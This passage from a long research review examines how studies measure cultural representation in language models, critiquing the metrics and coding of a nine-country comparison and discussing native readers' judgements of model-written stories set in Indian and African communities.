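The measures can behave very differently. Suppose, for example, that people give architecture 60 per cent, customs 30 and cuisine 10, while a model gives them 34, 33 and 33, hardly distinguishing between the three facets. The differences are 26, 3 and 23 percentage points, so the mean squared error is (0.26² + 0.03² + 0.23²)/3, or about 0.04. Its square root is about 0.20, so the model is typically off by about 20 percentage points.

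For the cosine, the products add up to 0.336, and dividing by both vector lengths, 0.678 and 0.577, gives 0.86. Pearson correlation uses each share's difference from the average of 33.3. These differences are 26.7, −3.3 and −23.3 for the people, and 0.7, −0.3 and −0.3 for the model. The model's differences are tiny, but the formula ignores their overall size. The correlation is high, at 0.92, because architecture is above average in both lists and the other two facets are below it.

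The table compares this model with two others, judged against the same people:

| Model's shares (architecture, customs, cuisine) | Pearson | Cosine | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34, 33, 33 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.040 |
| 33, 33, 34 | −0.80 | 0.85 | 0.044 |
| 50, 20, 30 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.020 |

Moving one percentage point from architecture to cuisine changes the correlation from 0.92 to −0.80, while the other measures barely change. The model in the bottom row matches people much better than the one in the top row and has half the squared error, yet its correlation is lower. A nearly flat profile can therefore have a very high or very low Pearson correlation because of differences too small for readers to notice.

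A single large facet can also dominate the correlation. In the Japanese survey answers, architecture accounts for about 87 per cent of the variation among the eleven shares, measured by squared distance from their average. A model's correlation with Japan therefore depends mainly on the share it gives architecture, and it could put the other ten facets in the wrong order without lowering the correlation much.

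Cosine similarity has the opposite weakness, because it rarely gives a very low score. In the example, a perfectly flat profile would still score 0.85. The model with shares of 33, 33 and 34 also scores 0.85, even though it puts people's least important facet first. A high cosine therefore doesn't show that a model preserves the relative order of the facets, although Van Liemt and colleagues present it as a measure of this. A rank correlation, which compares only the order of the items in two lists, would test this directly. They don't report one, although the order of importance is their first research question. They use Pearson and cosine to compare models country by country, and mean squared error to compare facets across the nine countries.

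### People's answers and models' replies are coded differently

Van Liemt and colleagues write that their calculation for models "directly mirrors" the one for people. The division at the end is the same, but several of the steps before it are different:

| | Survey answers | Models' replies |
|---|---|---|
| What was asked | What is most important in your own culture | Mostly, to describe the country |
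| Typical length | A few words | Often several paragraphs |
| Autorater | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Labels requested | The one best category | Every facet mentioned |
| Guidance on categories | Names only | A definition and an example for each |
| Category outside the eleven | Other | History |

The number of labels matters most. To show the autorater how to label a model's reply, the researchers wrote a sample paragraph about Japan that mentions sushi, temples, the tea ceremony, bowing, sumo wrestling and a belief in spirits. They gave it five labels: cuisine, architecture, social practices, sports and values. If a survey respondent had written the same paragraph, the survey instructions would have allowed only one label, so it would have counted as a single facet instead of an even spread of five.

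The difference in length adds to this. A respondent who types "Borobudur" has mentioned one facet, whatever the instructions, while a model that writes four paragraphs will almost inevitably mention several.

The history facet probably matters less. The autorater could assign it to a model's reply, which makes twelve facets, but the published vectors have eleven entries, so the researchers presumably removed history before calculating the shares. The categories for people's answers didn't include history, so an answer about the past had to go under another category, such as important figures or "Other".

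Van Liemt and colleagues defend asking people and models different questions. They wanted to know what models write in ordinary use, such as planning a trip, and few users ask a chatbot what is most important in a culture. That is reasonable to study, but the researchers could still have labelled both kinds of text using the same instructions. They could also have asked the models the survey question as an extra test, requesting answers of similar length to people's. Any remaining gap would then be harder to attribute to the method.

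### Counting dishes and books

The facet method can show that a model mentions food, but not which food. In *MAKIEVAL*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) counted the specific things that models name. They asked seven models for texts of about 50 words on everyday scenes, such as a person from a given country having dinner. Other scenes involved drinks, clothes, books, music and transport. The prompts covered 19 countries and regions in 13 languages, and each model answered each prompt 500 times. Some prompts left the country out, and others only hinted at it with a common local name, such as Juan for Spain.

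An autorater, GPT-4o-mini, picked out the dishes, books and other items in each text. Software then looked them up in Wikidata, a public database that gives each item a number that is the same in all languages. A dish's Japanese and English names therefore count as the same item, and the texts don't need to be translated. Some names have more than one meaning, such as "lemon", which can be a fruit or a film. For these, the software followed Wikidata's chain of categories upwards from each possible match and kept the one that led to the right topic, in this case food.

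Zhao and colleagues calculate four scores from the matched items:

- Granularity is the share of items that are specific. Spaghetti counts as specific, and "pasta dishes" does not.
- Diversity is the number of different items.
- Specificity is the share of items that Wikidata connects with the country in the prompt.
- Consensus measures how far a model names the same items in two languages. It is the number of items that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in either. If a model names sushi, ramen and tempura in English, and sushi, ramen and miso soup in Japanese, the consensus is 2/4, or 0.5.

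Even the most consistent model averaged a consensus of only 0.21, so what a model writes about a country depends heavily on the language of the prompt. Prompts in a country's own language produced slightly more variety, averaging 26.5 different items against 23.6, though there were many exceptions. This dependence on language makes it more important to know which languages the nine-country study used.

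Counting items can reveal problems that counting facets misses. *To Kill a Mockingbird* appeared in 499 of 500 texts generated from an English prompt about books and the United States. The facet method would record 500 mentions of literature and show no problem. Specificity would also be almost perfect, because the novel is American. Only the diversity score, which was close to 1, shows that the model kept naming the same book.

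Zhao and colleagues, however, did not ask anyone what they expected. A model scores higher on their measures by naming many specific things from the right country, whether or not people there care about them. A text about a Japanese family dinner could name five real Japanese dishes that no family would serve together and still score well on granularity and specificity.

Researchers could combine the two approaches. Many survey answers name particular things, such as hanbok or Borobudur, which researchers could look up in Wikidata and search for in the models' replies. That would show whether a model mentions the same buildings and dishes as the people surveyed. It would not work for values or manners, which Zhao and colleagues exclude because their method handles only concrete things.

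## What did the nine-country comparison find, and does it hold up?

Van Liemt and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku covered the facets of a culture much more evenly than people do. They also found that GPT-4o and Claude matched people less well in countries culturally distant from the United States, and that the three models' errors were nearly identical. The counting method explains much of the evenness, and evenness alone is enough to make the errors look nearly identical. The link with cultural distance is based on only nine countries.

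### What people named

Architecture had the largest share of labels in all nine countries, averaging 45 per cent. Customs averaged 14 per cent, cuisine and values about 7 per cent each, and sport only 0.5 per cent. These shares varied widely between countries. The table shows the six largest facets as percentages of each country's labels.

| Country | Architecture | Customs | Cuisine | Values and beliefs | Communication | Performance and art |
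|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 32 | 18 | 11 | 12 | 3 | 8 |
| France | 36 | 10 | 14 | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| Germany | 40 | 13 | 6 | 9 | 11 | 5 |
| India | 48 | 16 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Indonesia | 48 | 21 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Italy | 50 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Japan | 56 | 12 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Mexico | 53 | 17 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| South Korea | 44 | 14 | 4 | 10 | 14 | 3 |

Some of the differences between countries are too large to be due to chance. About 69 of the 505 South Korean answers fall under communication, which covers language, accents and gestures, compared with only three of the 514 Indian answers. Cuisine's share of answers is ten times as large in France as in India.

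The paper doesn't always pick out the right contrasts. It describes France as giving disproportionate importance to communication, although Germany and South Korea gave it more, and it highlights customs in India, although Indonesia, Brazil and Mexico all had higher shares. Differences between the smaller facets mean little because they are based on so few people. The figure for performance and art in Japan is based on seven respondents, and the figure for religious rituals in Mexico on four. None of the 464 Brazilians' answers counted as fashion, but this is weak evidence that fashion doesn't matter to Brazilians.

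### Why the models' profiles came out flat

The paper charts the models' profiles but doesn't print the shares. It describes the profiles as balanced and encyclopaedic, and says the models "over-index equally on all dimensions", meaning that they give every facet more weight than people do. That can't be literally true, because the shares in a profile add up to 100 per cent. The models give ten facets more weight than people do, so they have to give the eleventh, architecture, much less. The impression of excess probably comes from the charts. Each is scaled to its own largest value, so an even profile fills the chart, while a profile with one large value looks small.

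Marking each facet as present or absent makes an even profile almost inevitable when replies are long. Each reply counts only once towards a facet, so even a facet that appears in every reply has a share of just one divided by the average number of facets per reply. If replies mention eight facets on average, no facet can exceed 12.5 per cent. Japanese respondents gave architecture 56 per cent, and a model could match that only if its replies averaged fewer than two facets each. No model could do that when asked for "everything" about Japan, however well it understood the country.

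This also means that the length of a model's replies can change its score. Suppose a model mentions architecture in every reply and the other ten facets as often as one another. If its replies cover five facets on average, architecture gets 20 per cent and the others 8 per cent each, and the cosine similarity with the average human profile is 0.83. If its replies cover ten facets, the shares become 10 and 9 per cent and the similarity falls to 0.62, even though both sets of replies could devote the same proportion of their words to buildings. Some of the difference between the three models may therefore reflect how much they write. The average number of facets per reply would help to show how much of the difference this explains, but the paper doesn't give it.

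The method ignores emphasis, and this affects the main result, although Van Liemt and colleagues treat it as only a loss of nuance. If the models' profiles are as even as the paper describes, architecture should be by far their largest error. An exactly even profile, with 9.1 per cent for each facet, would typically be 37 percentage points off for architecture and only four or five for cuisine, values, or performance and art. Yet the paper singles out those last three facets as badly weighted.

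The prompts are also less realistic than the researchers claim. They justify asking models different questions from people by saying that the prompts reflect realistic uses such as travel, but only one of the 85 templates mentions a visit, and some use wording that few users would, such as saying that more information about the country "is desired". An even survey of topics is also a sensible reply to someone who asks for everything, so we can learn little from it about which parts of a culture a model treats as most important.

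### Does alignment fall with distance from the United States?

GPT-4o matched people best in France, Italy and Mexico, and Gemini in the other six countries, as measured by Pearson correlation and cosine similarity. Claude scored lowest in all nine. GPT-4o's and Claude's scores fell as a country's cultural distance from the United States increased, while Gemini's showed no significant trend. Van Liemt and colleagues concluded that some leading models are better calibrated to cultures similar to the American one.

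They measure distance with the cultural fixation index, or CFST, which Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020) presented in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*. Biologists use the original fixation index to measure how much two populations differ genetically. The cultural version treats each survey question as a gene and each answer as a variant of that gene.

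Suppose two thirds of people in one country answer yes to a question, but only one third in another do. Two people picked at random from the same country will give different answers 44.4 per cent of the time. If the countries are pooled in equal numbers, that rises to 50 per cent. The index is the increase divided by the pooled figure, (0.500 − 0.444)/0.500, or 0.11. It is 0 when the same share of people says yes in both countries, and 1 when everyone in one says yes and everyone in the other says no. The distance between two countries is the average of this index over many questions. Muthukrishna and colleagues used World Values Survey answers given by about 170,000 people in 80 countries between 2005 and 2014.

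The next table lists the nine countries by distance. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the cosine similarity between a perfectly even profile and each country's respondents.

| Country | Distance from the United States | Score of a perfectly even profile |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 0.061 | 0.54 |
| Brazil | 0.072 | 0.71 |
| Mexico | 0.077 | 0.52 |
| France | 0.079 | 0.68 |
| Germany | 0.080 | 0.63 |
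| South Korea | 0.092 | 0.59 |
| India | 0.093 | 0.54 |
| Japan | 0.115 | 0.50 |
| Indonesia | 0.178 | 0.55 |

Indonesia is so far from the other eight countries that it accounts for 72 per cent of the variation in distance, measured by squared deviation from the average. The slope of any trend line therefore depends heavily on how well a model matches Indonesian respondents. The published ages for that sample are among those in doubt. With only nine countries, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.67 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

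The even profile in the table is identical for every country, so it can't reflect knowledge of any culture or a preference for one. Its scores still fall with distance, with a correlation of −0.33. It scores worst where people's answers were most concentrated on architecture, and in this sample of nine, such concentration happens to be slightly more common in the distant countries. Part of the decline for GPT-4o and Claude could have the same cause. This doesn't explain why Gemini's scores didn't decline too, so there may also be a real difference between the models.

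Being distant from the United States is also not the same as being non-Western. On this index, Brazil and Mexico are closer to the United States than France and Germany are, and Norway, at 0.124, is further away than Japan. Muthukrishna and colleagues warn that two countries at the same distance from the United States may be very different from each other. They also found an average distance of 0.11 between regions of India, which is more than the distance between India as a whole and the United States.

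The index measures attitudes, whereas the profiles mostly concern buildings, customs and food. According to the Association for Psychological Science's guide to the index, *Cultural and Psychological Distance*, the questions cover politics, group membership, beliefs, social relations, law, money and sexuality, plus miscellaneous subjects such as leisure and the arts. There is no category for food, dress or architecture. Attitudes may well correlate with what people name as important in their culture, but nobody has shown that they do in these nine countries.

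A decline with distance would fit earlier evidence. *Which Humans?*, by Atari, Xue and colleagues, compared models' performance on psychological tasks with that of people around the world. The models most resembled people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and the resemblance fell steeply with distance from those societies, with a correlation of −0.70. The nine-country study adds only weak support, and it leaves out the most direct test because the United States is not one of the nine countries, although 498 Americans took the survey.

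### Gemini as prompt writer, labeller and subject

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best results in most countries, but it also wrote the prompt variations and labelled all three models' replies, including its own. A model might recognise a facet more readily in text that resembles its own writing.

Labelling its own replies could either raise or lower Gemini's score. If it found more facets in its own replies than in the other models', its profile would become more even and match people less well. If it found fewer, its score would probably rise. Van Liemt and colleagues describe a check by hand for the survey answers but not for the models' replies, so the size and direction of any effect are unknown. People, or a model from another company, could relabel a sample of the replies to find out.

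The comparison also mixed models of different sizes. Claude 3.5 Haiku was one of Anthropic's small, inexpensive models, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was much larger, so Haiku's low scores are poor evidence about Anthropic's models in general.

### Do the three models make the same mistakes?

For each country and facet, van Liemt and colleagues subtracted the people's share from the model's share, which gave 99 errors per model. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.971 for Gemini and GPT-4o, 0.977 for Gemini and Claude, and 0.968 for Claude and GPT-4o. The researchers concluded that the models share a bias that comes from similar training data, and that switching models would do almost nothing to solve the problem.

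But the calculation subtracts the same human shares from every model's shares. If the models' own shares vary little, the errors are mostly the human shares with the sign reversed, so they will be highly correlated whether or not the models have anything in common. The example below, which is not from the paper, shows how strong this effect is, using the average human profile and two invented models. Model B plays down every facet that Model A favours, except architecture.

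| Facet | People | Model A | Model B | A's error | B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 45.2 | 10 | 10 | −35.2 | −35.2 |
| Customs | 14.2 | 11 | 7 | −3.2 | −7.2 |
| Cuisine | 7.2 | 7 | 11 | −0.2 | 3.8 |
| Values and beliefs | 6.7 | 11 | 7 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Communication | 6.2 | 7 | 11 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Performance and art | 5.9 | 11 | 7 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| Important figures | 3.4 | 7 | 11 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
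| Religious rituals | 3.4 | 11 | 7 | 7.6 | 3.6 |
| Events | 2.9 | 7 | 11 | 4.1 | 8.1 |
| Fashion | 1.5 | 11 | 7 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| Sports | 0.5 | 7 | 11 | 6.5 | 10.5 |

The two models have nearly opposite profiles, with a correlation of −0.96, but their errors correlate at 0.95, mainly because both are 35 points below people on architecture.

Suppose the models are unrelated instead of opposed, so that each model's shares vary independently around an even profile. If those shares have a standard deviation (typical distance from the average) of *s*, and people's shares have a standard deviation of *h*, the expected correlation between two models' errors is *h*²/(*h*² + *s*²). In the average human profile, *h* is about 12 percentage points, so an *s* of 2 points gives a correlation of 144/148, or 0.97. Over all 99 combinations of country and facet, *h* is slightly larger, at 12.6, and the correlation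 is 0.975. Three unrelated models with nearly even profiles would therefore produce the published figures.

The models probably do share habits, since their developers train them on much of the same web text. But a correlation of 0.97 isn't enough to show this, because judging three even profiles against one very uneven standard could also produce it.

A partial correlation could tell them apart. It measures how far two models' shares still agree after removing what the human shares can predict. Models with a common bias would score well above zero, unrelated models around zero, and the two invented models above close to −1. Van Liemt and colleagues could run this test on their existing data. They could also replace one model's profile with a random, nearly even one. If the correlation stayed near 0.97, the figure would not be evidence of anything about that model.

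A positive partial correlation would still not prove that training data caused the bias, because a single autorater labelled all the replies. If that autorater overused one category, it would skew all three profiles in the same direction. Labelling some of the replies with a different model would help rule this out.

The paper also reports agreement for each facet separately, across the nine countries, so the large gap between architecture and everything else no longer dominates the calculation. The average correlation falls to 0.82, and is only 0.35 for events. These figures may also overstate the models' agreement, because they still come from subtracting the same human shares from every model.

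### Is it a tourist gaze?

Residents in this study concentrated on sights. They named the Colosseum, Borobudur and the Berlin Wall, and architecture led the next facet by at least 13 percentage points in every country. If the models' profiles were nearly even, the models gave landmarks far less weight than residents did. Van Liemt and colleagues suspect the models of a tourist gaze, but a model with one should give too much weight to sights and too little to everyday life.

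The paper is also inconsistent about what the models get wrong. According to the abstract, they neglect people's social and value-based priorities, but the discussion includes social practices among the "exotic" facets they favour. The human shares only partly support the abstract. People gave customs 14 per cent, so an even profile would underrate customs, but they gave values less than 7 per cent, so it would slightly overrate values.

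The paper also argues that the models miss the private, "back stage" side of culture that respondents prioritised. The survey data don't support this, because only a minority of answers described that side of culture. One Indonesian quoted in van Liemt and colleagues' report on the survey, for example, described preparing offerings to God and the ancestors before a celebration or when building a house. The wording of the question may have encouraged people to name landmarks, so a differently worded survey might support the argument better.

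A narrower version of the idea could still be right, because models might choose the examples a tourist would within each facet. One South Korean respondent named the 63 Building, a skyscraper in Seoul. A model asked about Korean architecture might write about royal palaces, and the two answers would be identical in the facet count. To test this, researchers would have to compare the specific buildings, dishes and customs that people and models name.

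### Newer models

The developers of all three models have since replaced them, and nobody appears to have repeated the nine-country comparison on models from 2026. Two studies from September 2026 cover related questions about newer models, but neither involved having the models describe a country in writing.

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average ratings that 90 societies gave in a survey. More than 25,000 people had rated how appropriate 15 kinds of behaviour, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, were in each of ten situations. The models' estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the survey averages did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about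 a given behaviour, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. They did best on kissing and flirting and poorly on ordinary behaviour such as talking.

Eriksson and colleagues found a different kind of flatness from the one in the nine-country study. The models made societies too similar to each other, but within a single society they spread their ratings more widely than the survey respondents did. So there is no sign here that newer models treat everything within a culture as equally important, although rating behaviour is a very different task from describing a country.

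The study also shows how a bias towards certain countries can appear larger than it is. The models' errors were smaller for more developed societies, with correlations between −0.52 and −0.77. But more developed societies also tended to have more typical norms and ratings that varied more between scenarios, and societies with these features were easier to estimate. After Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for both features, most of the link with development disappeared, and in some cases all of it. The nine-country study needs a similar adjustment for how concentrated people's answers are.

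Eriksson and colleagues found a clearer sign of an American default by comparing each model with itself. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own ratings for the United States, and for the fourth model the United States came second. A shared human standard can't explain this result, because both sets of ratings came from the same model. But when the researchers compared the default ratings with the survey's real averages, the United States ranked between fourth and 24th closest out of 90 societies, depending on the model, so the default was not an especially accurate picture of Americans.

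Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, obtained better results with questions from the World Values Survey. They asked Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash to estimate how people in 40 countries would answer, then placed the estimates on a two-dimensional map of values. The models missed countries' real positions by an average of 0.15 to 0.24 units, while the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre of the map. The models mostly kept countries as far apart as the survey does. The task may have been easier because researchers have published and discussed World Values Survey results for decades.

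The models' errors also do not increase with cultural distance from the United States. Four of the five countries that the models placed least accurately were Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, and the one they placed most accurately was Iran. Iran is further from the United States than any of those four on Muthukrishna and colleagues' index.

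## What do native readers find wrong in model-written stories?

In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) had people across India read stories that language models had set in their home regions and mark whatever seemed wrong. Local readers can judge whether a wedding in a model's text resembles the weddings they go to, which counts of facets, dishes and books can't show. A story is a demanding test because its details have to fit together. A dish has to suit the region, the time of day, the occasion and the family eating it.

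### Seven kinds of fault

The researchers began by finding out what readers object to. They recruited 24 people at an academic institution in India, with an average age of about 24. Nine discussed stories in three focus groups, and 15 worked individually. Each read at least three English stories by GPT-4 about festivals, weddings, childhood or daily life in their region. The researchers sorted the objections into seven categories of misrepresentation:

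| Category | What the story contained | What the reader objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | A wedding guest wears a mundavalya, a Maharashtrian ornament | Only the bride and groom wear one |
| Unlikely scenario | The streets of Pune are decorated for a single wedding | No ordinary family could afford this |
| Cliché | Filter coffee is a staple of every South Indian home | Many people there prefer tea |
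| Oversimplification | A meal includes "Kolkata fish curry" | The city has many fish dishes, each with its own name |
| Factual error | A character visits a named market in Guntur | The market doesn't exist |
| Linguistic error | A character calls her aunt "phuphaji" | The word means the husband of one's father's sister |
| Logical error | The priest at a Hindu temple is called Father Thomas | A priest with that name belongs in a church |

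Spotting a cultural inaccuracy takes local knowledge, whereas anyone can look up a factual error. The study's guidelines acknowledge that clichés, unlikely scenarios and oversimplifications need not be errors. Plenty of South Indians do drink filter coffee, but one reader objected to the word "every" and to the choice of a drink that outsiders already associate with the region. Another participant said, "I would say the writer is not from India."

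Naming a region's most famous dish risks a cliché, but writing only "fish curry" risks an oversimplification. To avoid both, a writer needs details that are specific but not famous. In one story, Carnatic music, the best-known classical style of southern India, drifted from a temple in Kerala at dawn. A reader pointed out that the early-morning music in Kerala's temples is called *sopanam*.

### What 108 annotators marked

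For the main study, Bhagat and colleagues hired 108 annotators from 71 cities, towns and villages. Each read five stories set in a place the annotator knew well. Some stories were in English and others in the annotator's own language. Six models wrote the stories from 12 prompts, such as a visit to a local market or a young person's conflict between tradition and personal wishes. Annotators highlighted each passage that bothered them, assigned it to a category and explained why.

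Annotators made 2,925 marks in 540 stories, an average of 5.4 per story, or about one every five sentences. Eighty-eight per cent of the stories had at least one mark. Annotators also rated how relatable each story was, giving an average of 3.25 out of 5.

The 88 per cent figure includes non-cultural errors, such as misspellings and plot holes, because these also count as misrepresentations. Cultural inaccuracy was the most common category in the English stories, but it averaged only 0.8 marks per story.

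Stories in Hindi, Bengali, Nepali and Tamil, which have a moderate amount of digital text, had 56 per cent more faults than English ones. Stories in nine languages with less text, including Telugu, Punjabi and Urdu, had four times as many. Linguistic errors increased the most. Cultural inaccuracies were less common than in English, at 0.7 per story in the first group and 0.4 in the second, where the stories also contained fewer cultural details to get wrong. The models write worse Telugu than English, but these figures don't show that they misdescribe the culture more often in Telugu.

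Stories set in smaller towns also had more faults. The median story set in a place with fewer than 100,000 people had one more fault than the median story set in a city of over a million. The effect is modest. If we pick one story of each kind at random, the chance that the small-town story has more faults is 21 percentage points higher than the chance that it has fewer. The increase in faults was largest for cultural inaccuracies and factual errors, as one would expect if the models' training data contained less about small towns. Aya 32B was the only one of the six models that didn't follow the pattern.

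Readers tended to find stories with more marked faults less relatable, but the rank correlation was weak, at −0.27, so they were also responding to a good deal that the marks don't cover.

### Saying little or getting it wrong

A model can avoid mistakes about food by never naming a dish. To check for this, Bhagat and colleagues had GPT-4.1 count the culturally specific items in each story, meaning words or phrases for things particular to a culture, such as a garment or a ritual. GPT-4.1 also identified which items the annotators' marks were about.

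| Model | Faults per story | Items per story | Items per sentence | Share of items wrong | Relatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 87.1 | 2.1 | 4.5% | 4.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 75.9 | 1.9 | 8.3% | 3.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 | 73.5 | 1.1 | 7.1% | 3.3 |
| Aya 32B | 7.8 | 69.6 | 1.8 | 11.4% | 2.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.5 | 62.0 | 1.8 | 10.9% | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 45.7 | 2.1 | 8.6% | 3.3 |

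Llama 3.3 had the fewest faults, but it also named the fewest items. Gemini named nearly twice as many and got a much smaller share wrong. That works out to roughly four wrong items per story for both models, so Gemini included about 40 more details with about the same number of mistakes. Its stories were also the most relatable.

Bhagat and colleagues describe two kinds of failure. They suspect that Llama writes generic stories, and they say that Qwen and Aya fill theirs with cultural details that are often wrong. But Llama named 2.1 cultural items per sentence, as many as Gemini and more than the other four models, which casts doubt on the description of its stories as generic. Llama's stories seem to have been short, at roughly 22 sentences against 41 for Gemini, so they had room for fewer items and fewer mistakes.

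The models in this table also show no trade-off between specificity and accuracy. Gemini named the most items and got the smallest share of them wrong, so a better model can be both more specific and more accurate. For a single model with fixed knowledge, though, each extra detail is another chance to be wrong. The lower-resource languages fit this pattern, with fewer items and fewer cultural inaccuracies.

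The item counts are a rough guide to how much culture a story contains. GPT-4.1 looked for items under headings as broad as landscape, furniture and transport, and Bhagat and colleagues don't report checking its counts by hand. Highlighting also can't capture what a story leaves out.

The most similar study outside India is *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026). Nineteen people from five African communities (Hausa, Kikuyu, Luo, AmaXhosa and Xichangana) judged 199 illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes, then discussed them in focus groups. Some of their complaints resemble the Indian ones. Kikuyu, Luo and Xhosa participants found sadza, a Zimbabwean food, in stories about their own communities. One story treated *umxhentso*, a Xhosa dance, as something to eat. In Mozambique, a participant noticed that the Portuguese sounded Brazilian.

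Participants also objected to stories with no obvious errors. A Xhosa participant called one "a story anybody from any culture could narrate". A Kikuyu name in an otherwise unrelated story seemed "thrown in", so adding correct details doesn't necessarily help.

For *Synthetic Data Generation for Culturally Nuanced Commonsense Reasoning in Low-Resource Languages* (2025), Pranida, Genadi and Koto had native speakers correct machine translations of short Indonesian stories into Javanese and Sundanese, two languages of the island of Java, and replace names, buildings and food with local ones. Two raters gave the resulting stories full marks for fluency and correctness, but agreed that a story was culturally relevant in only 18 per cent of the Javanese cases and 14 per cent of the Sundanese ones.

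Models may also be reusing a shared plot and inserting local names and objects when they write for different countries. Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, had five models write children's stories on 125 topics for 193 nationalities. They trained a classifier to predict the nationality from the text, then removed the words most associated with each nationality until the classifier no longer worked. This required removing only 9 to 17 per cent of the vocabulary, and the remaining text was more alike across countries than the original stories. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, likewise describe the stories of one OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, as homogeneous and culturally stereotyped.

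Bhatt and colleagues had no native raters read the stories, so it is unclear whether readers would mind the shared plots. Children's stories about honesty may also have similar plots whoever writes them. To find out how much of the similarity comes from the models, researchers would need stories on the same topics by writers from different countries.

### Do models know better than they write?

A model that puts a mundavalya on a wedding guest may lack the information about who wears one, or may have it and fail to use it. Only the first problem calls for more information. To tell the two apart, Bhagat and colleagues turned the annotators' marks into questions. One story put a statue of the Manipuri hero Paona Brajabashi in the wrong place, and the resulting question was where in Manipur the statue stands. An OpenAI model drafted the questions, and 61 people checked them and rewrote or discarded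 the bad ones. That left 1,683 questions, 568 in English and 1,115 in Indian languages.

On average, the six models answered 77 per cent of questions correctly in English and 60 per cent in Indian languages. The averages were almost the same, at 76 and 60 per cent, on questions drawn only from a model's own stories. Models could therefore usually answer questions about the things they had got wrong in their stories. Bhagat and colleagues conclude that most faults come from models failing to apply what they know.

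But a question is easier than a story because it shows which detail matters. One story served pakhala, a dish of fermented rice, at a wedding feast in Odisha. To avoid the mistake, the model would have had to leave the dish out without being prompted to check whether it belonged. The corresponding question listed three dishes and asked which one people don't usually serve at such feasts.

Some of the questions can also be answered correctly by guessing. In English, 43 per cent are true-or-false or multiple choice, compared with 28 per cent in Indian languages, which may exaggerate the gap between the two. Other questions hardly test cultural knowledge, such as one about which of two sentences on kolam, a South Indian floor drawing, contains a cliché. The answers aren't always certain either. When two people checked the same question, they agreed 82 per cent of the time on whether the answer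 was correct, and only 69 per cent on whether it was the only possible one.

Still, most of the questions ask for a single word, which is hard to guess. If ignorance caused most of the faults, each model should also have done clearly worse on questions about its own faults than on the full set, but only some did. In English, Gemini's score fell from 86 to 78 per cent, while Llama's rose from 82 to 87. This counts against ignorance as the main cause, if the questions test what went wrong in the stories. The models still got about a quarter of the questions about their own faults wrong in English and about two fifths in Indian languages, so ignorance probably explains a sizeable minority of the faults.

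As with the BLEnD questions, the result can depend heavily on whether the model is given answer options. In the Igbo test, Uzor and colleagues asked the same 59 questions in two ways. GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87 per cent of the time, but when it had to explain the answer in a few sentences, only 2.3 per cent of its explanations were fully correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 97.2 and 26 per cent. Only one person graded the explanations, but strict marking alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The difficulty of storytelling can't be the reason either, because the test involved no stories. The models may have rejected wrong options without knowing the right answer.

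Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, reported a similar gap. They asked 18 openly available models to name figures such as the sun god in ten mythologies. The models chose the right name 67 per cent of the time when given a list of ten, but only 26 per cent of the time without the list. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity, and it correctly identified the culture of a name in a sentence 79 per cent of the time. They infer that the models have the knowledge but lose it when producing an answer.

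That inference is too strong. A classifier that used only the spelling of the names scored 60 per cent. Recognising Ukko as a Finnish name is easier than recalling who the Finnish sky god is. And when a model failed on all five wordings of a question, its wrong answers rarely matched, which looks more like guessing than suppressed knowledge.

*Knowing Is Not Telling* (Sun, Chen and Jiang, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that models leave out cultural facts they know. The study covered nine peoples who live on both sides of China's south-western border, such as the Miao, known elsewhere as the Hmong. Models answered yes-or-no questions about links across the border and, separately, open questions about the same people. They often confirmed a link but described the people as if they belonged to a single country. Single-country descriptions ranged from 10.1 per cent of GPT-5.1's answers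 in English to 62.6 per cent of DeepSeek-V3.2's in Chinese. Three other recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed the same mismatch. A model that tends to say yes could pass the yes-or-no test without knowing much, but the facts were simple, so trouble recalling them is a less likely explanation here than in the mythology test.

Supplying cultural knowledge should improve the stories if missing knowledge is the main problem, but the results are mixed. In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (2025), raters from ten national cultures judged stories set in their countries, and giving the model outside information did not significantly change how culturally aware they found the stories. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) reports that stories improved when the prompt included relevant cultural knowledge.

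A more direct test would be to give a model its own story and ask it to find the cultural mistakes, without saying where they are. If it found the pakhala at the wedding, it must have had the knowledge and failed to use it. If it found the mistake only when asked about that dish, the 77 per cent would be weak evidence of what the model can do in a story.

### How much does the 88 per cent show?

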